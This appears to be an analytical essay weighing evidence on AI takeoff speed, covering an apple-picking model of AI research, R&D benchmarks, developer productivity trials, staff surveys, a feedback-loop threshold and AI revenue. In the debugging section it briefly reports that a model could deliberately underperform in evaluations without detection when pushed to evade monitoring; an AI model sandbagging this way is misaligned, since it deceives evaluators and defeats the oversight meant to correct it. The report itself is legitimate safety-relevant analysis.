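If an agent can beat a person for $1,000, it might seem that running it a hundred times would replace a whole team. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why it doesn't. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks the low apples quickly and cheaply, but it can't reach the high ones however long it works. The share of apples left on the tree is:

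remaining = λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples that AI can reach, *x_H* and *x_A* are spending on people and on AI, and *r_H* and *r_A* are how quickly each finds apples. The first term covers the low branches, which both people and AI search. Only people search the high branches.

Suppose half the apples are within AI's reach, and AI finds them ten times as fast as people do for the same money. With *r_H* at 0.1 and *r_A* at 1, people and AI working separately would find these shares of all the apples:

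| Units of spending | People alone | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 32% |
| 3 | 26% | 48% |
| 7 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 86% | 50% |

AI is far ahead at first, but people catch up at about seven units of spending, which is AI's expenditure horizon in this example. By then, running the agent again finds almost nothing. The best plan is to spend the first 2.2 units on AI, which finds 44 percent of the apples, and the rest on people. AI gives research a one-off boost, after which human progress continues at its old proportional rate.

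A better model can find improvements that earlier models couldn't, so each new generation brings another boost. Cunningham and Shetty show that progress sustains itself if each generation, without human help, improves the next by more than the previous one improved it. This depends on how many improvements are just slightly too hard for the current model to find. If there are many, a slightly better model finds a lot of them, which makes the next model better still. Otherwise, the boosts get smaller and people remain essential.

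The apple-picking model is therefore equally consistent with fast takeoff, slow takeoff and persistent bottlenecks until someone knows the shape of the tree. It also leaves out how people and agents help each other. A human discovery can bring new apples within AI's reach, and AI can help people search the high branches faster.

Other attempts at AI research do look like a search for easy improvements. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on improving the training of a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the training time by roughly 11 percent. Karpathy had missed these improvements, but he did not consider them novel research.

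### Well-defined problems and research judgement

AI's results depend heavily on how clearly someone has defined the problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test in which models rewrite a program that trains a small AI model, making it as fast as they can. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how inefficient the starting program is. In the speedrun, for example, agents gained only 1 or 2 percent on a program that people had already spent about 1,650 hours improving. METR notes that most AI research benchmarks have no human score, or only the score that people reach in 8 or 40 hours. A model can beat that score easily and still add little to work that specialists have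 refined for years.

Debugging is harder for AI because nobody can say in advance what the solution looks like. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced researchers solve in hours or days. These failures may not always show a lack of ability. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

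Choosing what to do next is even harder to test. Anthropic selected 129 points in its researchers' work between January and March 2026 where the researcher had gone off course. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, judged whether the model's choice or the researcher's was better. The judge preferred Mythos Preview's choice 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025.

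The 64 percent comes from moments that Anthropic selected because its researchers had made a poor choice, so it does not show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than they do. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. If those two rates applied generally, about two thirds of the researchers' decisions would have to be poor for AI to match them overall.

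The improvement between models is more informative, because both were tested on the same 129 moments. But with a sample that size, each percentage is uncertain by about 8 points either way, and the judge came from the same family as the models. The result suggests that research judgement improves along with other abilities, which is some evidence against a permanent human bottleneck.

Anthropic also gave agents an open problem in AI safety, how to train a strong model using a weaker one as its supervisor. A score of 0 percent meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 percent meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23 percent in a week. The agents reached 97 percent after 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed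 every experiment. But the result did not transfer cleanly when Anthropic tried it on full-scale models. This is the most important caveat for takeoff, because a feedback loop needs improvements that work in the next leading model.

### What the mathematical results show

AI's most impressive research in 2026 was in mathematics. With help from Claude, the mathematician Levent Alpöge found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, one of eighteen problems that Stephen Smale set for this century. An OpenAI model answered half of another well-known problem by constructing a group that is not "sofic", which mathematicians had been unable to find. In November, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann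 Hypothesis* (2026).

AI's mathematical ability had improved very quickly. In an essay published that April, Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao describing AI as good at "knocking off the easiest of the problems". He was discussing the hundreds of questions that Paul Erdős left behind, about fifty of which AI had helped to solve. Seven months later, AI had helped to prove the most famous conjecture in the subject. AI's current limits are therefore weak evidence about what it will be able to do in a year.

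It is less clear how much of this work AI did alone. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that an employee who was not a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end. METR also cautions that a simple request can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the answer.

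Mathematics, like Go, lacks most of the obstacles that could slow a software intelligence explosion. A computer can check a proof with little computation, and a correct proof stays correct however anyone uses it, but researchers may need a training run costing millions of dollars to discover that a promising training method fails.

Even in mathematics, the overall pace of discovery is hard to measure. METR looked at lists of open problems, including one that Ben Green compiled in 2018. Mathematicians solved 13 of Green's problems from 2019 to 2025, or just under two a year. In 2026 there were three more full or partial solutions by mid-August, two of them with AI. At the earlier rate, the chance of three or more solutions in that period would be about 11 percent. The list therefore gives only weak evidence of acceleration, though METR compiled this count before the Riemann proof.

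### Narrow and broad capabilities

If AI research were mostly like mathematics, the Riemann proof would suggest that an explosion is close. METR's figures up to August 2026 suggest that the two fields differ:

| Kind of discovery | Change in 2026 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Software security flaws | Sharp acceleration | 39 reported in the encryption library OpenSSL by early August, up from 6 in all of 2025 |
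| Mathematical results | Some acceleration, hard to measure | Three problems from well-known lists solved wholly or partly with AI |
| Faster algorithms | No clear acceleration | The chess program Stockfish still gains about 50 Elo points a year |

METR examined seven series of algorithmic improvements, including the speedrun, and none sped up the way the discovery of security flaws did. METR finds this puzzling because several teams had reported that AI easily improved the best known algorithms. One possible reason is that people have spent far more on using AI to find security flaws than to improve algorithms. Another is that AI companies have little incentive to publish better training methods. Anthropic also limits how much its public models help with developing leading AI systems. The lack of public acceleration may therefore be weak evidence about progress inside the companies.

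Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which produce economic output. The feedback loop requires only the narrow ones. With such uneven progress, AI could become superhuman at optimising its own training, and perhaps at mathematics and coding, while improving at its old pace in work where answers are hard to check. Algorithmic efficiency would then improve faster without any acceleration in economic growth.

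To outside observers, a narrow acceleration would at first look like a fast takeoff, with rapid progress inside AI companies and little change in the economy. It would become a fast takeoff only if the gains spread to other abilities. If they did not, AI would be extraordinarily good at mathematics and programming but might still take years to match people at running a business or a laboratory. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's evidence of acceleration at Anthropic also comes largely from tasks with clear answers.

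The acceleration could also end within AI research. Suppose training requires two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI halves the compute that process needs, the total falls from 100 to 75. Halving it again brings the total to 62.5, but further improvements can't bring it below 50. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. In a real case, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve made one important calculation in the training of Gemini 23 percent faster, which shortened the whole training run by 1 percent. Even if the calculation had taken no time, the run would have been only about 5 percent shorter.

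### Which results would discriminate

Another record on a research benchmark, or another famous theorem, would tell us little about takeoff speed, because both sides expect more of them.

A better test would let an agent work on a company's current training methods with budgets of, say, $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million, then use its improvements in a full-scale model. If the gains flattened as the budget grew, as in the speedrun, AI would still be finding only the easy improvements. If they kept pace with human gains at every budget and held up in the full-scale model, there would no longer be an expenditure horizon. METR notes that many companies would consider AI research fully automated if this were true across the whole field. This result would be strong evidence against the bottleneck view's claim that AI will keep depending on people, but it wouldn't rule out a bottleneck from compute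 shortages.

The company would have to repeat the test with each new model to separate fast from slow takeoff. Suppose the horizon went from a few thousand dollars to no limit in one generation. If this had a 30 percent probability under fast takeoff and 10 percent under slow, it would favour fast takeoff by 3 to 1. A horizon that grew by a similar factor with each model over several years would favour slow takeoff. The six models METR tested are a first step, but the oldest two had horizons of zero, so they give no growth rate to extrapolate.

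The existing tests probably have a likelihood ratio of between 0.8 and 1.1 for fast over slow takeoff. This range is a judgement that weighs evidence on both sides. Agents that make small, real improvements to AI training fit Christiano's claim that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it. A fast takeoff from a single discovery predicts such improvements less clearly. AI's sudden progress in mathematics fits fast takeoff slightly better, because AI went from solving easy problems to solving the hardest within months, with little visible effect on the rest of the world.

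## Measured speed-ups inside AI companies

Tests such as METR's NanoGPT experiment measure what AI achieves on its own. Inside AI companies, people and AI mostly work together, so the strength of the feedback loop depends on uplift, the factor by which AI tools multiply a person's or company's research output. An uplift of 2 means the same staff produce twice as much. Randomised trials measure uplift best, but the most careful ones involved programmers outside AI companies. The evidence from inside the companies consists of staff surveys and a few statistics they chose to publish.

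### Randomised trials of programmers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. The participants were 16 developers of large open-source projects, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. The researchers compared the average times:

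change in time = (time with AI allowed ÷ time without AI) − 1

The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20 percent. Over 246 tasks, AI actually increased their time by 19 percent, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. Experts in economics and machine learning had expected it to save nearly 40 percent.

The developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, so AI could not improve the result by producing longer code or splitting the work into more pieces. Earlier field studies counted lines of code or completed changes and found increases of 14 to 51 percent.

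The measured slowdown is now out of date. The main models were Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, fewer than half of the developers had used the main AI editor before, and they knew their own code unusually well. But the trial remains the best evidence on how accurately people judge how much AI speeds them up. The developers' estimates were off by about 40 percentage points, and they did not notice that AI was slowing them down.

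METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). AI cut task time by 18 percent, a speed-up of about 1.2 times, for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, and by 4 percent for the 47 new recruits. Both confidence intervals include no effect.

METR does not trust these figures, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One said he avoided tasks that would take him twenty hours alone and two with AI. For example, a developer might have six tasks that take an hour with or without AI, and four that take an hour with AI but four hours without it. AI would cut the total from 22 hours to 10, an uplift of 2.2. If the developer withheld the last four tasks, the trial would measure no uplift.

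METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Developers who ran several AI agents at once had difficulty saying how long any one task had taken. METR thinks the true uplift was probably higher than it measured, and that these developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. But it calls the data very weak evidence of the size of that increase.

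*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) examines how much the missing tasks and developers could affect the result. The trial's overall speed-up was about 6 percent, and assumptions chosen to favour a high figure raised it to about 20 percent. No adjustment can fully account for the developers who never joined, and AI may speed them up the most.

METR is considering several new study designs. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. Researchers could set the tasks themselves, which would stop developers from withholding any. They could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but then even fewer people would volunteer.

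An easier method is to study records of people's work with AI. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, AI made the tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast, depending on the person. METR's researcher treats these figures as a soft upper bound and believes the true speed-up was much lower. The transcripts cover only work that people gave to AI, and nobody measured how long the tasks would take without it.

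### What staff say about their own uplift

In surveys, people make that guess themselves. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. It asked separately how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer for speed was 3x. For value, the medians on three differently worded questions were between 1.4x and 2x.

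The speed-up in work can exceed the gain in its value because people use AI for things they would not otherwise have done. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week on ordinary work, at the usual pace, and 10 hours on data dashboards that would have taken 90 hours without AI. The week's output would have taken 120 hours without AI, so the researcher worked three times as fast. If the dashboards are worth only as much as 15 hours of ordinary work, the week's output is worth about 1.1 times as much as an ordinary week's. Value is closer to what matters for takeoff, because faster AI development requires more research progress rather than more code.

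Even the answers about value may be too high. About 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could see public results of the work for two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

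Anthropic's staff have reported larger speed-ups. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that they estimated a 2x uplift from Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and about 4x from Claude Mythos Preview two months later. The question may have encouraged high answers. METR suspects that respondents thought about how long their present tasks would take without AI, which counts the full time the dashboards would have taken. METR also notes that the first survey had fewer than 20 respondents, while the second polled 130 people on the company's Slack. A change in who answered could explain some of the doubling.

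Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, estimates the true uplift from Mythos Preview at about 1.6x. The answers to Anthropic's more detailed questions also give some reason for caution. Of 18 researchers, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four more gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. These ratings seem low for people who believed their own output had quadrupled, though a tool can help a lot without being able to replace anyone.

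### What the companies count

The published statistics show very rapid adoption. Chan and colleagues report these figures from Anthropic, and Cunningham and colleagues add the last two rows:

| Company | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of approved code that AI wrote | From a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision | From 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August |
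| Anthropic | Lines of code added per engineer per day | About 8 times as many in spring 2026 as in 2024 |
| OpenAI | Share of research compute spent on running AI for internal coding | Up 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 |

The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up engineers. An engineer may still decide what the code should do, check it and fix it, and may have spent only part of the day typing code before using AI. Lines of code are also a flawed measure of output because AI can write more of them to do the same job, a problem METR's trial avoided.

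OpenAI's figure measures what the company gives up to use AI, because it could have used the same compute for experiments, and this makes the figure harder to dismiss as enthusiasm. But a share cannot exceed 100 percent, so one that grew 100-fold must have started at 1 percent or less. It could have risen from 0.01 to 1 percent or from 0.5 to 50 percent, and OpenAI has not said which. The share cannot keep growing at that rate for another six months unless it is still below 1 percent.

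Of the four measures, Anthropic's rise from 1 to 26 percent comes closest to measuring research automation. The odds that AI completed a given piece of work this way roughly doubled every month. If they kept doubling, the share would have passed 50 percent in October. A figure for the end of 2026 would therefore show whether the remaining work is much harder to automate.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

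Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also finds that AI is automating some components of the work but people remain involved. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It also reports that the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google DeepMind credited to more compute and organisational investment.

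Six weeks later the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression when he told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the quality of recent models and the speed of their release (Faisal 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). He meant that AI helps researchers design, tune and debug its successors, and he did not claim the process runs without people. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

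Both accounts can be true. If returns to research are about one, research effort must triple each year for algorithmic efficiency to keep tripling. If a company's staff and experimental compute only double that effort, AI must multiply it by another 1.5. AI would then be a major factor in that year's gains, but progress would not accelerate. More frequent releases are also compatible with steady progress, because a company can release several versions of the same generation.

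The October report deserves more weight than the interview because only the report directly addresses the overall pace. But it covers a period before the models Kavukcuoglu was discussing, and a company may prefer to sound more cautious in a safety report than in a newspaper. AI writes most of the code at Anthropic too, yet only Anthropic's index shows a clear acceleration, which suggests that the amount of AI-written code does not determine the pace of progress.

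### Why faster coding need not mean faster research

A hypothetical research project takes ten weeks: four writing code, three deciding what to try and interpreting the results, and three waiting for training runs.

| What AI speeds up | Length of project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, by a factor of 4 | 7 weeks | 1.4 |
| Coding, until it takes no time | 6 weeks | 1.7 |
| Coding and thinking, by a factor of 4 | 4.75 weeks | 2.1 |
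| Coding and thinking, until they take no time | 3 weeks | 3.3 |

A fourfold gain in coding speed makes this project less than 1.5 times as fast, and no gain in coding speed alone can double its pace. The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's 26 percent. If AI did that part of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, staff would finish 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with the other 74 percent, so the true figure could be higher, but AI would have to help a great deal to produce a fourfold speed-up.

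Researchers can of course start another project while they wait. They then run more experiments at once, until the company's hardware limits them. A simple way to describe this gives labour and compute weights equal to their shares of research spending, which are roughly one third and two thirds:

pace of research = labour^(1/3) × compute^(2/3)

With compute fixed, a fourfold uplift in labour makes progress 1.6 times as fast, and a 1.6-fold uplift makes it 1.2 times as fast. Published estimates are close to these results. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* also puts the effect of a 1.6-fold uplift at about 1.2, and cites Anthropic's view that a fourfold uplift would less than double its progress. In the AI Futures Project's default model, takeoff is still about two years away when AI research is 1.2 times as fast as it would be without AI's help.

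By this formula, labour would have to become about seven times as productive to explain the 1.9-fold acceleration that METR found in Anthropic's index. Even the staff's estimate is lower. Either something besides AI contributed to the acceleration, or labour matters more at Anthropic than its share of spending suggests. The formula's weights could also change as AI learns to choose better experiments.

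### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask how large the uplift would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or hardware. Their condition has three factors:

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

Here the factor *r* is the returns to research. The factor *e* is the proportional increase in research effort when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and *c* is the number of ECI points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises about 2.7-fold (one unit of natural logarithm).

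Each factor describes one step in the loop. Better AI adds to research effort (*e*), research effort improves algorithms (*r*), and better algorithms make AI more capable (*c*). Each improvement leads to a larger one if the product of the three factors is above one, but the improvements shrink and eventually die out if it is below one.

Cunningham and colleagues use their estimate of 1 for *r*. For *c* they use 6.5, from a comparison of models' ECI scores with their training compute. At that rate, ten times as much compute adds about 15 points. Putting in these values gives:

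1 × *e* × 6.5 > 1, so *e* > 1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15

One ECI point must therefore add at least 15 percent to research effort, because gaining a point through better algorithms takes about 15 percent more efficiency. When *r* is 1, that gain makes new ideas harder to find, so keeping the same pace takes 15 percent more effort. If the new point of ability adds more effort than that, progress speeds up. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research 15 percent more productive.

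For the actual value of *e*, Cunningham and colleagues use the survey at Anthropic. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best Claude model in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. If uplift rose from 1 to 4 over those 16 points, then:

*e* = ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

That is 9 percent per point, well below the 15 percent threshold. Uplift would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over the same 16 points to reach the threshold.

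A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. With *e* at 0.087, before rounding, the product of the three factors is 0.56. An initial gain in efficiency leads to a second gain 0.56 times as large as the first, a third 0.31 times as large as the first, and so on. Together, all the gains eventually add up to about 2.3 times the first. AI could roughly double a company's pace while remaining well below the threshold for an intelligence explosion.

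### How far to trust the 9 percent

The fourfold uplift is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. It also describes only labour, while *e* should describe all research effort, including experiments. If labour counts for one third, the uplift becomes a 1.6-fold rise in effort. Greenblatt's estimate for labour alone is also 1.6-fold. But *r* may be higher than 1. The table shows how the answer changes with these inputs, using Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models as the alternative value of *r*.

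| Rise in research effort over 16 points | Increase per point (*e*) | Strength of the loop if *r* = 1 | Strength if *r* = 1.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 8.7% | 0.56 | 1.06 |
| 2-fold | 4.3% | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| 1.6-fold | 2.9% | 0.19 | 0.36 |

Only the highest uplift combined with the high value of *r* passes the threshold, and just barely. If both are correct, the loop was already sustaining itself in spring 2026. That would be hard to reconcile with Google DeepMind's steady index, although Anthropic might have been ahead.

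The calculation also mixes figures for two different models. Staff gave the fourfold figure for Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are measured up to Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview probably scored three or four points higher than Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's own index, and using its score would lower *e* to about 7 percent.

The other inputs have problems too. The estimate of *r* rests mostly on old data. The value of *c* assumes that better algorithms raise ECI in the same way as more compute. That assumption may be wrong if some of the largest algorithmic gains depended on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

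*e* can also be estimated without a survey. Cunningham and colleagues show that if companies spend their research money where it achieves the most, *e* equals the share of that money spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by the percentage increase in AI researchers that would be worth as much as one ECI point. Older data suggest that this increase is about 15 to 30 percent. An *e* of 0.15 would then require companies to spend at least half of their research budget on running AI researchers, and an *e* of 0.09 would require roughly 30 to 60 percent. OpenAI used at most 1 percent of its research compute for internal coding at the start of 2026, which suggests that *e* was then far below 0.09. This method may understate *e* if companies were slow to adopt useful tools, and the 100-fold growth suggests that OpenAI was.

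Cunningham and colleagues expect *e* to rise, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The Anthropic surveys fit this. Uplift rose from about 1 to 2 over the first dozen or so points after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or 5 to 6 percent per point. It then rose from 2 to 4 between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which are perhaps seven points apart, so the increase was about 10 percent per point. However, this second figure comes from comparing two surveys of very different sizes.

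METR's respondents, by contrast, expected growth in their uplift to slow. They put their uplift at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 by March 2027. If ECI keeps rising by 15 points a year, the increase in uplift per ECI point would fall from about 3 percent to 1.5 percent. The forecast is weak evidence because people are poor judges even of their present uplift, but it shows that most technical workers did not expect the gains to compound.

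### What the companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues consider tracking this condition the most important measurement for judging whether AI progress will sustain its own acceleration. They list the data that companies could share:

| What is needed | Public evidence now | What companies could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Estimates from 3-fold to 10-fold a year | Training compute of models released since 2024 |
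| Growth of research staff | Total headcount | Researchers and engineers separately, by seniority |
| Compute for experiments | Estimates for a few companies | Spending by research area over time |
| Compute for running AI researchers | Almost nothing | The same |
| Total research effort | Some estimates of spending on compute | Annual research spending, with an index of input prices |
| Uplift from more capable AI | Surveys | A randomised trial that measures the benefit of extra capability |
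| AI's own contribution | Benchmarks | Results on real training problems for AI, people and mixed teams, and the share of technical advances that AI produced |

The trial would be the most valuable. A company could give some teams its newest model and others an older one, then compare their progress. Nobody would have to work without AI, the requirement that spoiled METR's second trial. If the models were only one point apart, a 15 percent difference in productivity could easily be lost in the noise. With models five points apart, a loop at the threshold would make the teams with the newer model more than twice as productive.

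Better surveys would cost much less. METR recommends that companies ask about value rather than speed, and that they question managers or productivity researchers, who are less likely to confuse being busy with making progress. Surveying the same people again would also show whether their earlier forecasts came true.

### Which view the speed-ups favour

A return of 9 percent and rising fits both main views. Christiano expects AI to make research noticeably faster before it can sustain an acceleration, and a slow takeoff would spend years in that stage. A fast takeoff driven by the research loop would pass through the stage more quickly, so we would be somewhat less likely to be in it at any given time. A fast takeoff from a single discovery might skip it. On its own, the level of uplift might have a likelihood ratio of about 0.8 for fast over slow takeoff.

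However, the speed of the change is weak evidence that AI research will go from mostly human to mostly automated within months. A rise from 1 to 26 percent of research work in five months, or a 100-fold increase in a share of compute in six, is only a little more probable in that case, because workers often adopt a tool quickly once it becomes good enough, whatever happens afterwards. The companies also chose which figures to publish and gain from seeming to be ahead. A likelihood ratio of 1.1 to 1.4 seems reasonable.

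Together these observations give a likelihood ratio of about 0.9 to 1.1 for fast over slow takeoff. Google DeepMind's report favours persistent bottlenecks over both fast and slow takeoff, perhaps by a factor of 1.3, because that view most clearly predicts that AI could write most of a company's code while progress continued at its old pace. Crossing the 15 percent threshold would count heavily against persistent bottlenecks but would not by itself favour fast takeoff, since a feedback loop whose strength is only slightly above one accelerates gradually. A jump from 9 percent to 30 percent within one or two model generations would be much more probable under fast takeoff.

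## Revenue, investment and economic growth

Christiano argued that AI revenue is already evidence about takeoff speed, because AI would earn less before growth becomes explosive in a fast takeoff than in a slow one. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, so AI would have to do an enormous amount of paid work before growth becomes explosive. In 2023 he estimated that general AI systems would be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year by then. A fast takeoff, unlike a slow one, could start with a company speeding up its AI research several times over without a noticeable change in the wider economy.

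### Christiano's calculation

Fast takeoff does not specify how much less AI would earn. Christiano chose a range from $10 million a year, roughly what ten people in a basement might earn, to $10 trillion, just short of slow takeoff. The range covers six tenfold steps, and he gave each step a probability of one sixth. If takeoff is fast, the probability that AI revenue passes a level X beforehand is:

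P(passing X | fast) = 1 − log₁₀(X / $10 million) / 6

If takeoff is slow, revenue is certain to pass every level in the range. The likelihood ratio in favour of slow takeoff is therefore one divided by the probability that revenue would reach a given level under fast takeoff. Christiano guessed that AI would earn about $1 billion in 2023, which is two steps up the range. For that level, the probability was 2/3, so the ratio was 3/2. At $100 billion, four steps up, the probability is 1/3 and the ratio is 3.

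By this method, rising revenue can only be evidence against fast takeoff. Christiano thought this was unavoidable. He compared someone who thinks the world will end at a fixed time with someone who thinks it could end at any moment before then. The second view becomes less likely the longer the world survives.

### Revenue in late 2026

AI revenue has since passed $100 billion. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the generative AI industry was approaching $200 billion a year in August, with OpenAI and Anthropic accounting for about $105 billion of that. Anthropic had reached $81 billion by 31 October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). OpenAI was at roughly $50 billion at the end of November (Forlini, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, 2026),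 which brings the two companies' total to about $131 billion. Most other developers are much smaller. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that six leading Chinese companies earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

The table updates Christiano's calculation, using $200 billion for the whole industry. It also shows the effect of raising the ceiling to $100 trillion, which Christiano accepted as more favorable to fast takeoff. Even an industry earning $10 trillion would be well short of doubling world output, so a fast takeoff could in principle still follow.

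| Annual AI revenue | Ratio for slow takeoff, $10 trillion ceiling | Ratio for slow takeoff, $100 trillion ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (Christiano's guess for 2023) | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| $100 billion | 3 | 2.3 |
| $200 billion (2026) | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| $1 trillion | 6 | 3.5 |

The ratios depend about as much on the bottom of the range as on the top. If the range starts at $1 billion, which counts only growth since 2023, the ratios for $200 billion fall to 2.4 and 1.9.

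The revenue figures are rough. Most are run rates, which extend the revenue of a recent period, sometimes a single month or even a day, to a full year. *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) reports Anthropic's actual revenue for the third quarter, which is equivalent to $68 billion a year. When customers buy through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's run rate at $50 billion, when earlier reports had implied about $70 billion.

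Errors of that size barely change the ratio, because the calculation uses the logarithm of revenue. Adding $20 billion to the industry's total raises the ratio only from 3.5 to 3.6. The definition of AI revenue matters far more. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four published figures for 2025, ranging from $37 billion for American companies' spending on generative AI to $1.478 trillion for all AI spending worldwide. With a $10 trillion ceiling, the lowest figure gives a ratio of 2.5 and the highest gives 7.2. Christiano's argument concerns general AI systems, so the narrower definitions fit it better.

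### Growth and investment

You and Bye calculate that the two companies' combined revenue grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at a rate of 7.5-fold a year until August 2026. Companies of this size have rarely, if ever, grown so fast. Since August, their combined revenue has risen from $105 billion to $131 billion, a much slower rate of roughly 2-fold a year. OpenAI's run rate had been flat for two months by the end of November and was about 20 percent below the company's expectations. Anthropic warned in its filing that its growth may slow sharply too (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*).

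The surge in early 2026 may have come from coding agents becoming good enough for everyday use, much as ChatGPT caused one in 2023. You and Bye describe such growth as a series of S-shaped curves, each of which starts when AI becomes good enough for a new kind of work and flattens once most potential customers have adopted it. The slowdown of autumn 2026 could be a pause between curves or the end of the final one, and a few months of data are not enough to distinguish the two.

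Christiano suggested that spending on AI might be a better measure than revenue, which depends on arbitrary facts such as whether a company buys a service or provides it internally. Anthropic has committed $900.9 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of it by the end of 2030. That is about $108 billion a year, well above its current revenue. In *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, DeLong compares the $30 billion that customers paid for generative AI in the first quarter of 2026 with a $100 billion build-out of chips.

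But investment mostly reflects what people expect AI to do. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies pay for most of their spending with outside investment. Investors would want data centres in place whether they expected AI to transform the economy gradually or expected a sudden jump in ability. Investment therefore has a likelihood ratio close to one.

### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects a fast takeoff, objected to Christiano's calculation because he did not regard language models as early forms of general AI. General AI, as he understands it, can work out new ideas, notice and fix its own mistakes, and keep building on the results indefinitely. He thought language models could do this only a little, and he expected the AI that takes off to be different in important ways. On this view, Christiano was in effect asking how much money a certain kind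 of ordinary software would make, and Byrnes's belief in fast takeoff implied nothing about that.

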